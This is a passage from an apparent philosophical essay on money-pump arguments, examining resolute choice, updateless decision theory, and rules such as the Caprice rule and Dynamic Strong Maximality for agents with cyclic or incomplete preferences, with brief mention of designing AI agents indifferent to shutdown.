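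On the second-order approach, the agent still prefers C to A but refuses C because a higher preference for being steadfast overrides that ordinary preference. Gustafsson answers that if a preference for steadfastness settles the matter, it belongs among the agent's overall preferences, to which the axioms of expected utility apply. He traces the second-order approach to a 1997 article by McClennen. But Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, reports that McClennen dismissed a mere liking for consistency with one's earlier choices. Piper agrees, because it is arbitrary whether a given person has such a liking.

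The fine-grained approach includes the same concern in the description of the outcomes. At node 3 the agent compares "A, having kept to the plan" with "C, having abandoned it". It prefers the first, so it refuses C. Gustafsson objects to this preference because the agent's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at node 3, and he does not think that having decided to do something is a reason to do it.

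He does not object to describing outcomes in detail. In his view, two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. A parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat can reasonably care about fairness, so a treat given fairly and a treat given unfairly are different outcomes. He sees no comparable reason to care about a plan for its own sake.

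In another version of the fine-grained approach, the agent dislikes being money-pumped. This makes it refuse A⁻ at node 1, but after that nobody can pump it, so it follows its ordinary preferences. It would take C at node 3, so it takes B at node 2. The agent therefore turns down A⁻ and gets B, although it normally prefers A⁻ to B. It does so only because A⁻ is a worse version of something it already had. But it could foresee that it would not end up with A either way, so Gustafsson says it should have treated the loss of A as a sunk cost.

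Under the conservative approach, the last of the six, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. At node 3 it prefers C, so it takes C, and the plan doesn't protect it. The approach is more useful to agents with incomplete preferences, which may have no preference between keeping and abandoning a plan. Gustafsson doesn't think rationality requires the approach even for these agents, because an agent without a preference either way does nothing obviously irrational by abandoning the plan.

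### The dilemma

If the agent prefers C to A at node 3, all things considered, it acts against its preference by refusing C. If it doesn't, it no longer has the preferences it was trying to protect. Gustafsson says that in this second case "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". His objection is to the agent's cyclic preferences. He never claimed that the agent chooses badly at node 1, where taking A⁻ may well be rational given those preferences.

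Only the constraint approach avoids both sides of the dilemma while still protecting the agent, and it does so by removing the agent's choice. The fine-grained approach faces the second side of the dilemma, even though the agent never changes its mind. Once we describe the agent's outcomes in full, its preferences may never have been cyclic.

Thornley restated the dilemma in a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. He wrote that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems instrumentally irrational, or changes them, which does not defend the original ones. Ihor replied that the agent's real preference is about its whole course through the decision tree, and that this preference is the same at every node. The agent seems to act against its preferences only if we evaluate each node in isolation.

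Ihor's reply works for Garrabrant's couple. They rank the policy with Atlanta as the fallback above the one with Boston, and they still do after the job in California falls through. When they move to Atlanta, they act on the only ranking they have of the policies available to them.

It doesn't work for the coffee drinker, because the cycle remains when we compare whole policies. An agent that refuses all three offers ends up with A, but even at node 1 it prefers the policy of refusing twice and then accepting, which leads to C. The agent therefore acts against a preference between policies, not only one between the options left at node 3. So Gustafsson's dilemma is a much more serious problem for cyclic preferences than for violations of independence.

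### Which account fits an updateless agent

All six accounts begin with an agent adopting a plan. A UDT agent may never have adopted one, since it follows the policy it would have chosen. McClennen's theory may allow for this. According to Piper, he accepted that what an agent would have resolved if it had considered the matter earlier can be relevant to its choice. This brings resolute choice closer to UDT than McClennen's usual emphasis on adopted plans suggests.

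The revision approach is a poor fit for a UDT agent because none of the three steps of UDT1.1 alters the agent's original preferences. Thornley has described how such an agent's choices would reveal this. In the standard pump, a resolute agent that planned for B will choose B over A⁻ at node 3, but it would have chosen A⁻ if those had been its only options from the start. No utility function over these outcomes fits both choices. A defender of updateless choice answered, correctly, that a utility maximizer could have produced any single sequence of the agent's actions, but this only means that we can't identify the agent's preferences from one run.

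The second-order and fine-grained approaches don't fit UDT either. A UDT agent refuses C because f* prescribes refusal for that input, and it doesn't need to care about following f*. A designer could make the agent value steadfastness, but then the agent would have different preferences. The conservative approach fails because a UDT agent follows f* even when it prefers the alternative.

That leaves the counter-preferential and constraint approaches, and the choice between them seems to depend on a detail of programming. If the agent has stored f*, it only looks up an answer at node 3. If it recomputes f*, it compares all eight policies, consults its preference for C over A along the way, and refuses C. Its behavior is the same in both cases, so it would be strange if it were rational in one and irrational in the other just because it had saved its earlier result.

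Gustafsson's point that planners still feel able to deviate carries little weight here, since a program that can only return f*(X) doesn't have that feeling. But this doesn't much help the defender of resolute choice, because every deterministic program can only return what its code determines. A sophisticated agent written as a program can only accept C at node 3, and can only pay for A⁻ at node 1. If being unable to do otherwise put the resolute program beyond criticism, it would put the sophisticated one beyond criticism too. We can still ask whether the designer gave the agent a good rule.

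The point about price is harder to answer, because even a low price would be a problem. If the agent can pay 50 cents to bind itself to refuse every offer, it will prefer that to paying $1 for A⁻. But it will then have paid 50 cents to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing each offer.

A UDT agent doesn't need to buy a binding device, because it was already running the same program when the offers began and would refuse C with or without the device. Building the agent took resources, but its builder spent them before node 1, so building it isn't an option in the tree. But if an agent that chooses afresh at each node has to convert itself into a UDT agent at node 1, the conversion is an extra option, and Gustafsson's objection applies in full.

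The constraint approach doesn't vindicate the agent's preferences. The Upfront Money Pump gives the agent a real choice at each node, so an agent that really cannot accept B or C isn't facing that pump. The constraint does keep the agent's money safe, which may be all a designer wants.

### What the options are at node 3

Perhaps an updateless agent's only preference at node 3 is its ranking of policies, so it has no local preference to act against. Whether this is right depends on what a preference is. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to form a particular, psychologically real ranking of two prospects if one were to compare them. Rabinowicz ties a preference between two options to what the agent would choose if it had only those two.

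The updateless coffee drinker prefers C to A on either interpretation, at least if we count a program's stored comparisons as a mental ranking. A copy of it started in a tree with only A and C would take C. It also uses this preference when it selects a policy, since the uncovered-choice rule compares pairs of outcomes. The agent therefore still has the preference even though its final output is a whole policy.

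It is less clear that the preference applies at node 3. On Rabinowicz's interpretation, it determines what the agent should choose when A and C are the only options. But the updateless agent chose among policies leading to A⁻, A, B and C, and the uncovered-choice rule permits A from that larger set. When the agent refuses C, it is carrying out the policy it chose.

Gustafsson would answer that A⁻ and B are gone by node 3, so A and C are the only options left. In an online discussion of a similar case, he wrote that the agent shouldn't be concerned about what it could have chosen earlier. This is the principle of separability, which resolute agents reject. He describes his case against resolute choice as the part of his argument that defends separability, but the charge that the agent acts against its preferences already relies on that principle, so someone who already doubted it could reasonably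 remain unconvinced.

But a defender of the updateless agent still has to explain why options that are no longer available should matter. Garrabrant's couple have an explanation, because they care about how fairly the whole policy treats each of them. It is hard to find an explanation for the coffee drinker. If they can now have only one lump of sugar or three, the fact that they could once have had two doesn't seem like a reason to take one. So I think Gustafsson is probably right that the refusal is not rational, although his argument falls short of a proof. Someone could still build an agent that refuses.

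### McClennen's and Gauthier's defences

McClennen thinks that an agent must be able to defend its plan both when making it and when carrying it out. Piper explains that McClennen defends resolute choice on the grounds that planning saves scarce resources that the agent values at both times. An agent that can't rely on its later selves has to use some of these resources to bind them in advance. A resolute agent achieves the same coordination without using them. In the Upfront Money Pump, it saves the payment for A⁻, and the self at node 3 values that saving as much as the self at node 1 did.

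By node 3, however, the agent has already refused A⁻, so it can take C without paying. McClennen's argument explains why the self at node 3 should be glad that the agent can coordinate, but it doesn't show what that self would lose by abandoning the plan now.

David Gauthier's more limited defense runs into a similar difficulty. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, calls McClennen's book groundbreaking but does not try to relate his own argument to it. According to Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Gauthier's test is that keeping a commitment is rational if you expect your life to go better than it would have if you had made no commitment at all. Suppose a neighbor helps you because you promised to mow their lawn. Once you have the help, you would rather not mow. But if the help was worth more to you than an afternoon's mowing, you are still better off mowing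 than if you had promised nothing.

We can apply the test to both money pumps. Without a commitment, a sophisticated agent ends up with C in the standard pump and A⁻ in the Upfront Money Pump, so those are the results that a plan has to beat:

| Plan leads to | Standard pump (C without a commitment) | Upfront Money Pump (A⁻ without a commitment) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails, since the agent prefers C | Passes |
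| B | Passes | Fails, since the agent prefers A⁻ |
| C | No gain | Passes |
| A⁻ | Fails, since the agent prefers C | No gain |

The test never permits a plan that leads to A⁻, so it gives the agent a reason to be resolute in the Upfront Money Pump. It is also stricter than the uncovered-choice rule, which permits A, B and C in both pumps. But Gauthier's test doesn't support a UDT agent's choice to pay after tails in counterfactual mugging, because paying leaves the agent $100 worse off than if it had never had a commitment.

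Gustafsson thinks this kind of test makes the wrong comparison. At node 3, the agent's alternative to keeping the plan is C, which it prefers. The agent would be worse off if it had never adopted a plan and had bought A⁻, but that is no longer an option. Likewise, in the lawn case, the alternative to mowing is to have had the help and not mow.

Derek Parfit (2001) disputes a broader version of Gauthier's view, which he describes as the view that a disposition is rational if having it is expected to be best for us, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. Parfit rejects the step from the rationality of the disposition to the rationality of the act. A bully might leave you alone if you are disposed to retaliate even if doing so would ruin you, which makes the disposition worth having. But if the bully attacks you anyway, it's hard to see how ruining yourself would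 be rational. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the collection of essays for Gauthier that includes Parfit's, calls his examples convincing and notes that Gauthier's theory seems to need the step he rejects.

An agent's designer can leave this dispute open, because they are choosing a disposition for the agent and don't have to show that every resulting act is rational. It is less obvious that people can choose to deliberate differently. In *Shall We Be Resolute?*, Uzan-Milofsky (2009) asks whether we can really change how we deliberate to benefit from cooperation, as Gauthier and McClennen believe. Piper points out that a resolute agent must at least remember how it ranked its plan against the alternatives and apply that ranking consistently over time. This can be difficult for a person but is easy for a program.

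Piper also gives a reason for resolve that doesn't depend on any gain. Phoebe resolves to drive a sick friend to the hospital, but is later inclined to pay for a limousine instead, which would cost her less overall. Piper thinks Phoebe still has a reason to drive, because following through on her resolve preserves a unified self. If so, Gustafsson is wrong that a past decision is never a reason by itself. But Piper also thinks unity rules out a cycle, so a resolute agent acts only on preferences that keep its ranking transitive. The coffee drinker would then have to stop acting on at least one of their three preferences, which puts them on the second side of Gustafsson's dilemma.

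### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

The defender of updateless choice who answered Thornley also asked why acting against a local preference should count as a drawback. Agents do the same in Newcomb's problem, where people often count it in favor of resolute choice. In the usual version, unlike the transparent one, the box that may hold the $1,000,000 is closed. Whatever is in it, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

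Even in Newcomb's problem, not everyone agrees that taking one box is rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* distinguishes, much as Easwaran does, between a disposition worth having and a rational act, and considers Parfit's case against Gauthier compelling. Someone who accepts that case can agree that one-boxers get rich and still think they choose irrationally. Even if taking one box is rational, it doesn't follow that refusing C is rational too.

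In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box depend on what the predictor expects you to do, so nobody can count on getting both the million and the extra thousand. The exploiter in the Upfront Money Pump makes no predictions and presents the same offers in the same order to anyone who keeps refusing. An agent can refuse A⁻, refuse B and then take C, as the myopic agent does, without paying anything or being punished for its disposition to take C.

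We could treat the agent as its own predictor. A sophisticated agent pays for A⁻ at node 1 because it predicts that it would take C at node 3. If it expected to refuse everything, it would refuse A⁻ and keep A. Its choice at node 3 then seems to determine whether it ends up with A or A⁻, much as an FDT agent's choice determines what the predictor puts in the box. This is the strongest argument for the comparison, and it is close to McClennen's argument about coordination.

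But it depends on the agent choosing by backward induction at node 1. An updateless agent selects a whole policy at once, and it could choose to refuse twice and then take C, which also avoids A⁻. It would have to turn down B at node 2 despite preferring B to C, so it would still override a preference. But it wouldn't have to refuse C to keep its money, whereas in Newcomb's problem an agent has to leave the $1,000 behind to have a good chance of getting the million.

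Winning also has a clear meaning in Newcomb's problem, because everyone involved prefers more money to less. The coffee drinker can say that A is better than A⁻, but its preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, so none of the three is best. Winning can then only mean not paying, which doesn't tell the agent which of its preferences to override.

Adding a predictor to the money pump would make little difference. Suppose the exploiter can read the agent's code and approaches only agents that will buy A⁻. The exploiter would then leave alone any agent that refuses A⁻, which is an advantage of having a fixed policy. But all four policies that refuse A⁻ would have this advantage, including the one that takes C at node 3.

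## Incomplete preferences, where the plan only breaks ties

An agent with cyclic preferences has to act against one of its preferences to keep its money in the Upfront Money Pump. An agent with incomplete preferences can escape the money pumps designed to exploit it by refusing offers it has no preference about, so its plan only has to settle choices that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson agrees that his objection to choosing against one's preferences does not apply in this case.

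Incomplete preferences are also easier to sympathize with than cyclic ones. The economist Robert Aumann thought the completeness axiom neither described people accurately nor had much appeal as a norm, as Sami Petersen recalls in *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, a talk from 2024. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg need not change that. Thornley hopes to build AI systems with gaps of this kind about when they shut down, so that they would not spend resources to hasten or prevent it. He also points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity take completeness for granted. (The Upfront Money Pump by itself needs only the strict preferences in the cycle.)

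### The two-step pump

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg less a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A:

1. At node 1 an exploiter offers B for A. If the agent refuses, it keeps A and the trading ends.
2. At node 2 the exploiter offers A⁻ for B. If the agent refuses, it keeps B.

A myopic agent has no preference at either node, so it may accept both offers and pay a dollar for the egg it started with. If it tosses a fair coin at each node, this happens one time in four. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the example in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

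Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. The two-step pump is not forcing, so an exploiter can't rely on it. The agent may want to keep the album once the exploiter has handed it over.

An agent that remembers its plan doesn't lose the dollar. Of the three possible results, only A⁻ is worse than another, so the agent plans to end with A or B. If it plans for B, it accepts the album at node 1 and keeps it at node 2. It has no preference between B and A⁻, so keeping the album doesn't override any preference.

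An agent with complete, transitive preferences wouldn't need the memory. If it were indifferent between B and A⁻, it would prefer A to B, because it prefers A to A⁻, and so would refuse the first trade. An agent with incomplete preferences may find B and A⁻ equally acceptable when they are the only options, but reject A⁻ and still accept B when A is also available. By node 2 the egg is gone, so without a record of it the agent can't tell that one of its two options is a bad result.

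### Caution instead of a plan

A sophisticated agent can't predict what it will do at node 2, because its preferences don't determine its choice there. Gustafsson proposes a cautious rule, on which it is irrational to choose one option over another if the first might turn out worse than the second and could not turn out better. The agent therefore keeps the egg, because accepting the album might lead to A⁻, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A.

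This works in the two-step pump, but Gustafsson then builds a forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump, against agents that are cautious in this way. The agent again starts with A. The exploiter offers to swap it for A⁻, then A⁼ (the egg less two dollars), then B, then B⁻ (the album less a dollar), and stops once the agent accepts. The agent has no preference between any version of the egg and any version of the album.

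The cautious agent reasons backwards:

- At node 4 it might keep A or take B⁻.
- At node 3 it therefore accepts B, because going on might leave it with B⁻ and couldn't get it anything better than B.
- At node 2 it chooses between A⁼ and B, and might take either.
- At node 1 it therefore accepts A⁻, because going on might leave it with A⁼ and couldn't get it anything better than A⁻.

The agent immediately pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson bases his argument for completeness on this money pump. A planner avoids the loss by refusing every offer, or by refusing twice and taking the album. Either way, it never turns down anything it prefers to what it ends up with.

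### The veto rule for subagents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, earlier proposed modeling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no subagent ranks the new item below the old one and at least one ranks it higher.

Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, use an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No single utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so the agent couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But two functions can fit them together, for instance these:

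| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second subagent | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both subagents rank pepperoni above mushroom, and they disagree about anchovy.

The veto rule stops the two-step pump. At least one subagent ranks the album below the egg, so the committee refuses the first trade and keeps the egg.

The rule fails in a slightly different case. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The second subagent vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps the mushroom pizza, even though both subagents prefer pepperoni. In general, the agent is offered B for A and then A⁺ for B, where A⁺ is a slightly better version of A. Nobody takes money from the agent in this sweetened pump, so by Gustafsson's standard nobody exploits it. But it ends up with something worse than it could have had, even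 though it knew about both offers.

Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the subagents would do better to make a deal, which would in effect fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. Thornley blames the veto rule instead. Under that rule, the agent compares each offer only with what it currently holds, so it can't take the second trade into account when it considers the first.

### The Caprice rule

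Thornley's alternative, the Caprice rule, also starts from a set of utility functions, but the agent applies them to the results of whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available sequence has a result that scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily, or at random, among the remaining sequences.

Under the rule, an agent that has turned down an option must not later settle for anything it likes less, which stops the two-step pump at node 2. The agent also must not settle now for anything it likes less than an option it will be able to get later. It therefore accepts the anchovy, because keeping the mushroom pizza would mean giving up the chance of pepperoni.

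The table shows where each way of choosing can lead:

| Way of choosing | Two-step pump | Sweetened pump | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, picks freely without a preference | A, B or A⁻ | A, B or A⁺ | A, B or B⁻ |
| Veto rule | A | A | A |
| Cautious backward induction | A | B or A⁺ | A⁻ |
| Caprice rule | A or B | B or A⁺ | A or B |

Only the Caprice rule avoids every result that is worse than another available one. It also lets the agent end with either kind of good, as the agent's preferences do.

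### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen gives a more general rule and proves that it works. The rule builds on one that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) for agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete. Such an agent might like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, without having any view about how X compares with Z. Bradley requires only that if an agent likes each option in a series at least as much as the next, it does not prefer the last to the first. This condition is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura.

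Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, has two steps:

1. Discard every option that is less preferred than another available option.
2. Discard every remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeat this until there is nothing more to discard.

Suppose someone is indifferent between tea and coffee and prefers juice to coffee, but has no preference between tea and juice. The first step removes coffee, and the second removes tea because it is no better than coffee, which leaves juice. Bradley proved that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

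Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies this test to plans. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

At node 2 of the two-step pump, keeping the album and swapping it for A⁻ both meet condition (a). But at the start, the plan of ending with the album was choiceworthy and the plan of ending with A⁻ was not, because the egg was still available. Condition (b) therefore rules out the swap. Since condition (b) applies only to plans that already meet condition (a), it never requires the agent to act against a preference.

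### Petersen's theorem

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An unexploitable agent is immune to forcing pumps. An opportunistic agent is also immune to pumps that merely permit a loss, and it never passes up a sure gain the way an agent following the veto rule did with the pepperoni.

Suzumura consistency alone makes an agent unexploitable when the tree contains no chance events, even if the agent is myopic and uses only Strong Maximality, because a forcing pump would have to lead it around a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids. Opportunism requires more, and Petersen shows that backward induction with ordinary maximality, or even with Strong Maximality, does not guarantee it.

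An agent that follows DSM always ends with an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, provided the agent is Suzumura consistent and knows the decision tree, which must be finite and have no chance events. This holds for both naive and sophisticated agents.

The proof for the naive agent relies on the fact that an option that is strongly maximal in one set is also strongly maximal in any smaller set that includes it, because removing other options can only remove reasons to discard it. So a plan that was strongly maximal at the start still meets condition (a) at every later node where the agent can complete it. At least one such plan always remains available, because each step the agent takes belongs to one, so condition (b) excludes every plan that was not strongly maximal at the start.

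With chance events, Petersen needs further assumptions:

- The agent has precise probabilities and a set of utility functions. It likes one plan at least as much as another if every function ranks it at least as high.
- Each function values a plan before a chance event at the average of what the plan leads to afterwards, weighted by probability.
- The agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree.
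- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The argument is then much like the one Jaffray gives for ordinary expected utility, except that it considers every utility function in the set. If the agent came to prefer a different continuation after some event, the original plan could not have been among the best.

A sophisticated agent that uses DSM doesn't need the last assumption to stay dynamically consistent. It still carries out its plan in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the chance of finding the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. But this is only because it predicts that it will take both boxes and plans to take them, so it will usually find the second box empty.

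Averaging utilities also builds independence into the theorem. Each function in the set obeys expected utility theory, so the agent's preferences can be incomplete but can't resemble those of Garrabrant's couple. The theorem protects gaps in an agent's preferences, not every departure from coherence. (Petersen has since written an article for the journal *Theory and Decision*, listed on PhilPeople, that characterizes the most permissive rule of this sort for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.)

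### Where the rules part ways

A designer could also adapt UDT1.1 to incomplete preferences by having it pick any policy that no other policy beats, judged from the agent's prior. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it makes no mistakes, then in a finite tree without chance events, this rule, the Caprice rule and DSM all permit exactly the outcomes that no other available outcome beats.

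After a mistake, a policy-choosing agent can act differently from one that follows DSM or the Caprice rule. The two-step pump has four policies, and the policy "refuse B at node 1, accept A⁻ at node 2" is as good as any, because it leads to A and never reaches node 2. Suppose an agent with this policy accepts B, the album, by accident. Under its policy, it then swaps the album for A⁻. An agent that follows DSM or the Caprice rule keeps the album, because it compares A⁻ with A, the egg it gave up. The designer of a policy-choosing agent could fix this by requiring good choices even at nodes the agent doesn't expect to reach.

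DSM and the adapted UDT differ in the drinks example. No drink beats tea, so an agent that only looks for an unbeaten policy may choose it, but DSM allows only juice. The case can't arise under the Caprice rule. If all of an agent's utility functions assign tea and coffee the same value, and none assigns juice a lower value than coffee, then an agent that prefers juice to coffee must also prefer juice to tea.

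The difference is widest in problems with predictors. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even though it would prefer to take both boxes. An agent following DSM never chooses against its preferences, so it takes both. Thornley extends the Caprice rule to uncertain trades by having the agent predict its own later choices, so an agent following that version would presumably take both too.

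| Situation | Unbeaten policy from the prior standpoint | Caprice rule | DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step pump | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Accidentally at node 2 with B | May take A⁻ | Keeps B | Keeps B |
| Tea, coffee or juice | Tea or juice | Can't arise | Juice |
| Transparent Newcomb | Leaves the $1,000 | Presumably takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |

Chance events raise a subtler problem, even without a predictor. Suppose an agent prefers more apples to fewer, and more oranges to fewer, but has no preference between any number of apples and any number of oranges. The agent chooses between four apples and one orange if a fair coin lands heads, and between one apple and four oranges if it lands tails.

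The policy "the orange after heads, the apple after tails" gives the agent an even chance of one orange or one apple. The opposite policy gives it an even chance of four apples or four oranges, which is clearly better. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the fruit the two policies give it.

Francis and Gustafsson discuss cases with this structure in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). Under one principle, Statewise Maximality, an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is certain not to give it a dispreferred outcome, which would permit the poor policy. They instead defend Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. Petersen's averaging assumption leads to the same conclusion.

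An agent that picks a policy before the toss and keeps to it will avoid the poor policy. But if it chooses again after the toss, remembering only which choices belonged to some good policy, it may follow the poor one without noticing. It could take the single orange after heads, which belongs to the good policy of always taking oranges, and the single apple after tails, which belongs to the good policy of always taking apples. Jaffray warns of the same danger when different selves follow parts of different plans. To avoid it, the agent has to remember what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Its plan still doesn't override any preference, but it now has to cover a branch that is no longer possible, as an updateless agent's policy does.

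### Breaking a tie and overriding a preference

Thornley contrasts this use of resolute choice with its use against cycles. In both the standard pump and the two-step pump, an agent that planned for B has to choose B over A⁻ at the last node. The agent with cyclic preferences would rather have A⁻, while the agent with incomplete preferences would be content with either.

The difference extends beyond these two trees. In a tree without chance events, suppose a plan leads to an outcome and the agent prefers no other available outcome to it. Any outcome the agent can still reach later was already available at the start, so the agent can carry out the plan without ever turning down something it prefers. An agent without cyclic preferences can always find such a plan in a finite tree, but an agent with cyclic preferences sometimes can't.

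Thornley proves something similar for an agent that keeps only a record of the options it has turned down. Suppose it can take X now, or go on and choose between Y and Z. It knows this and can predict its own choices, so it goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Its record could later force it to choose against a preference only if Y were worse than X, so that the record rules Y out, and Z were worse than Y. But if its preferences are transitive, both options would then be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on.

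The proof relies on transitivity, so it fails for cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might pass up X in the hope of getting Z. Its record then rules out Y, so it has to take Z even though it prefers Y. The instruction therefore makes this agent act against its preferences, which doesn't happen to an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute choice is therefore much weaker here. An agent with incomplete preferences can follow its plan without acting against its preferences or changing them. To show that such an agent is still vulnerable, Gustafsson has to argue that it is free to abandon its plan.

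### Does anything hold the agent to its plan?

Only one of Gustafsson's readings of resolute choice fits these rules: the conservative approach, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality requires it.

Gustafsson's example is node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump. The agent planned to keep the egg but can now swap it for B⁻, the album less a dollar. It didn't plan on B⁻ because it could have had the album (B) for free. It has since turned the album down, so that reason no longer applies. It has no preference between the egg and B⁻, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B⁻ now. Doing so would make the earlier refusal of B look like a mistake, but he treats that as a sunk cost.

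One could answer that the agent should assume its earlier choices were rational and act in a way that makes sense of them. In the two-step pump, accepting the album makes sense only if the agent then keeps it. Gustafsson replies that the agent has no reason at node 2 to care whether its choice at node 1 was rational. If it ends with A⁻, it should regret its first choice, because that is when it gave up something it prefers to A⁻. In its second choice, it gave up only the album, which it doesn't prefer to A⁻.

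This is a fair answer to the claim that breaking the plan is irrational in itself. It is less convincing as a reason to pay at node 1. Suppose the agent always keeps to its plans when it has no preference, and knows this about itself. Gustafsson says it should still be cautious, because his argument makes no assumptions about how confident it is in its later choices. But such an agent would be paying a dollar to avoid a loss it is certain it won't suffer. If it then unexpectedly broke its plan, it would be more natural to say its mistake was breaking the plan.

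An AI designer only needs the agent not to deviate from its plan. Thornley distinguishes the philosopher's conclusion that rational agents must have complete preferences from the claim, often made in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. A money pump supports the second claim only if the agents would actually fall for it. An agent programmed to follow DSM keeps the album at node 2, whether or not swapping it would be irrational.

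The same could be said of an agent programmed to refuse C in the Upfront Money Pump, but that agent would gain from having its policy deleted at node 3, since it could then take C, whereas the agent with the album would gain nothing from deleting its rule. Jaffray's worry that later selves may be unwilling to follow the plan is weakest here, because no self has to accept anything it likes less than what it could still get.

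The agent may not mind losing the rule at node 2, but it has a reason to want the rule beforehand. If it tossed coins at both nodes, it would have a 1/2 chance of ending with A, a 1/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of A⁻. A policy that shifted the 1/4 chance of A⁻ to A would be better according to all of its utility functions. So before the offers begin, the agent's existing preferences rank such a policy above tossing coins.

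## Offers the agent did not foresee and limits on its computation

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the whole decision tree before the first offer. Gustafsson requires this of any money pump, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. In practice, traders rarely announce all their future offers, so we also need to know how a plan or a policy performs when the agent receives offers it did not foresee.

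### Two kinds of loss from ignorance

Suppose someone is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy pizza, and prefers pepperoni to both. They have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. They don't know that they could then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, so they may keep the mushroom and miss the pizza they like best, even though their preferences are coherent. Petersen describes a case with this structure in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and blames the loss on what the agent didn't know.

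Now take the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It faces the standard pump, but it sees each offer only when it arrives, and it assumes that no more will follow. It is resolute, so it carries out every plan it adopts:

| Offer | Results it can see | Plan it adopts and carries out |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | A or C | End with C |
| B for C | C or B | End with B |
| A⁻ for B | B or A⁻ | End with A⁻ |

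The agent never breaks a plan, but each plan is finished before the next offer arrives, so being resolute makes no difference. It makes the same three trades as the myopic agent, and the exploiter can start another round from A⁻. The uncovered-choice rule doesn't help either, because with only two options it picks the preferred one.

By Gustafsson's definition, this is not a money pump, because the exploiter knew about the later offers and the agent didn't. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* likewise notes that such a loss might come from incomplete knowledge and not from the agent's preferences. Ignorance can make any agent miss the pepperoni, but it only partly explains the loss here. An equally ignorant agent might accept a trade only if it prefers the new item to the one it holds. Such an agent could go from A to A⁻ only if its preferences were cyclic, because it would have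 to prefer each item to the one before, and it also prefers A to A⁻.

Repeated losses are also harder to excuse. Gustafsson mentions a suggestion by Briggs that what matters is whether the exploiter acts as the agent expects, rather than which of them knows more. On that test, the first round is a loss to a better-informed trader. By the tenth round, the agent should expect more offers, so continuing to pay counts against it.

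Ignorance can also protect the agent, since a sophisticated agent pays in the Upfront Money Pump only because it foresees the later offers. An exploiter of a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences should therefore hide the later offers in the standard pump and announce them in the Upfront Money Pump.

### A policy that already covers the surprise

Defenders of UDT can reply that a surprise offer is another input. The policy that is best under the agent's prior includes a response to it, even if the agent never considered the offer beforehand.

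This helps only if the prior gives the later offers some probability. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 90% chance that the offer of C for A is the only one and a 10% chance that the whole standard pump follows. We can compare its policies by Fishburn's method, which averages the strength of preference over all pairs of results. I assume the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong and ignore the payment, which is too small to change the outcome.

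Consider the policy of accepting C and B but refusing A⁻. It leads to C with probability 90% and to B with probability 10%.

| Compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything (A) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) | 0.8 |
| Accept only C (C) | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Accept everything (90% C, 10% A⁻) | 0.09 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) | 0.17 |

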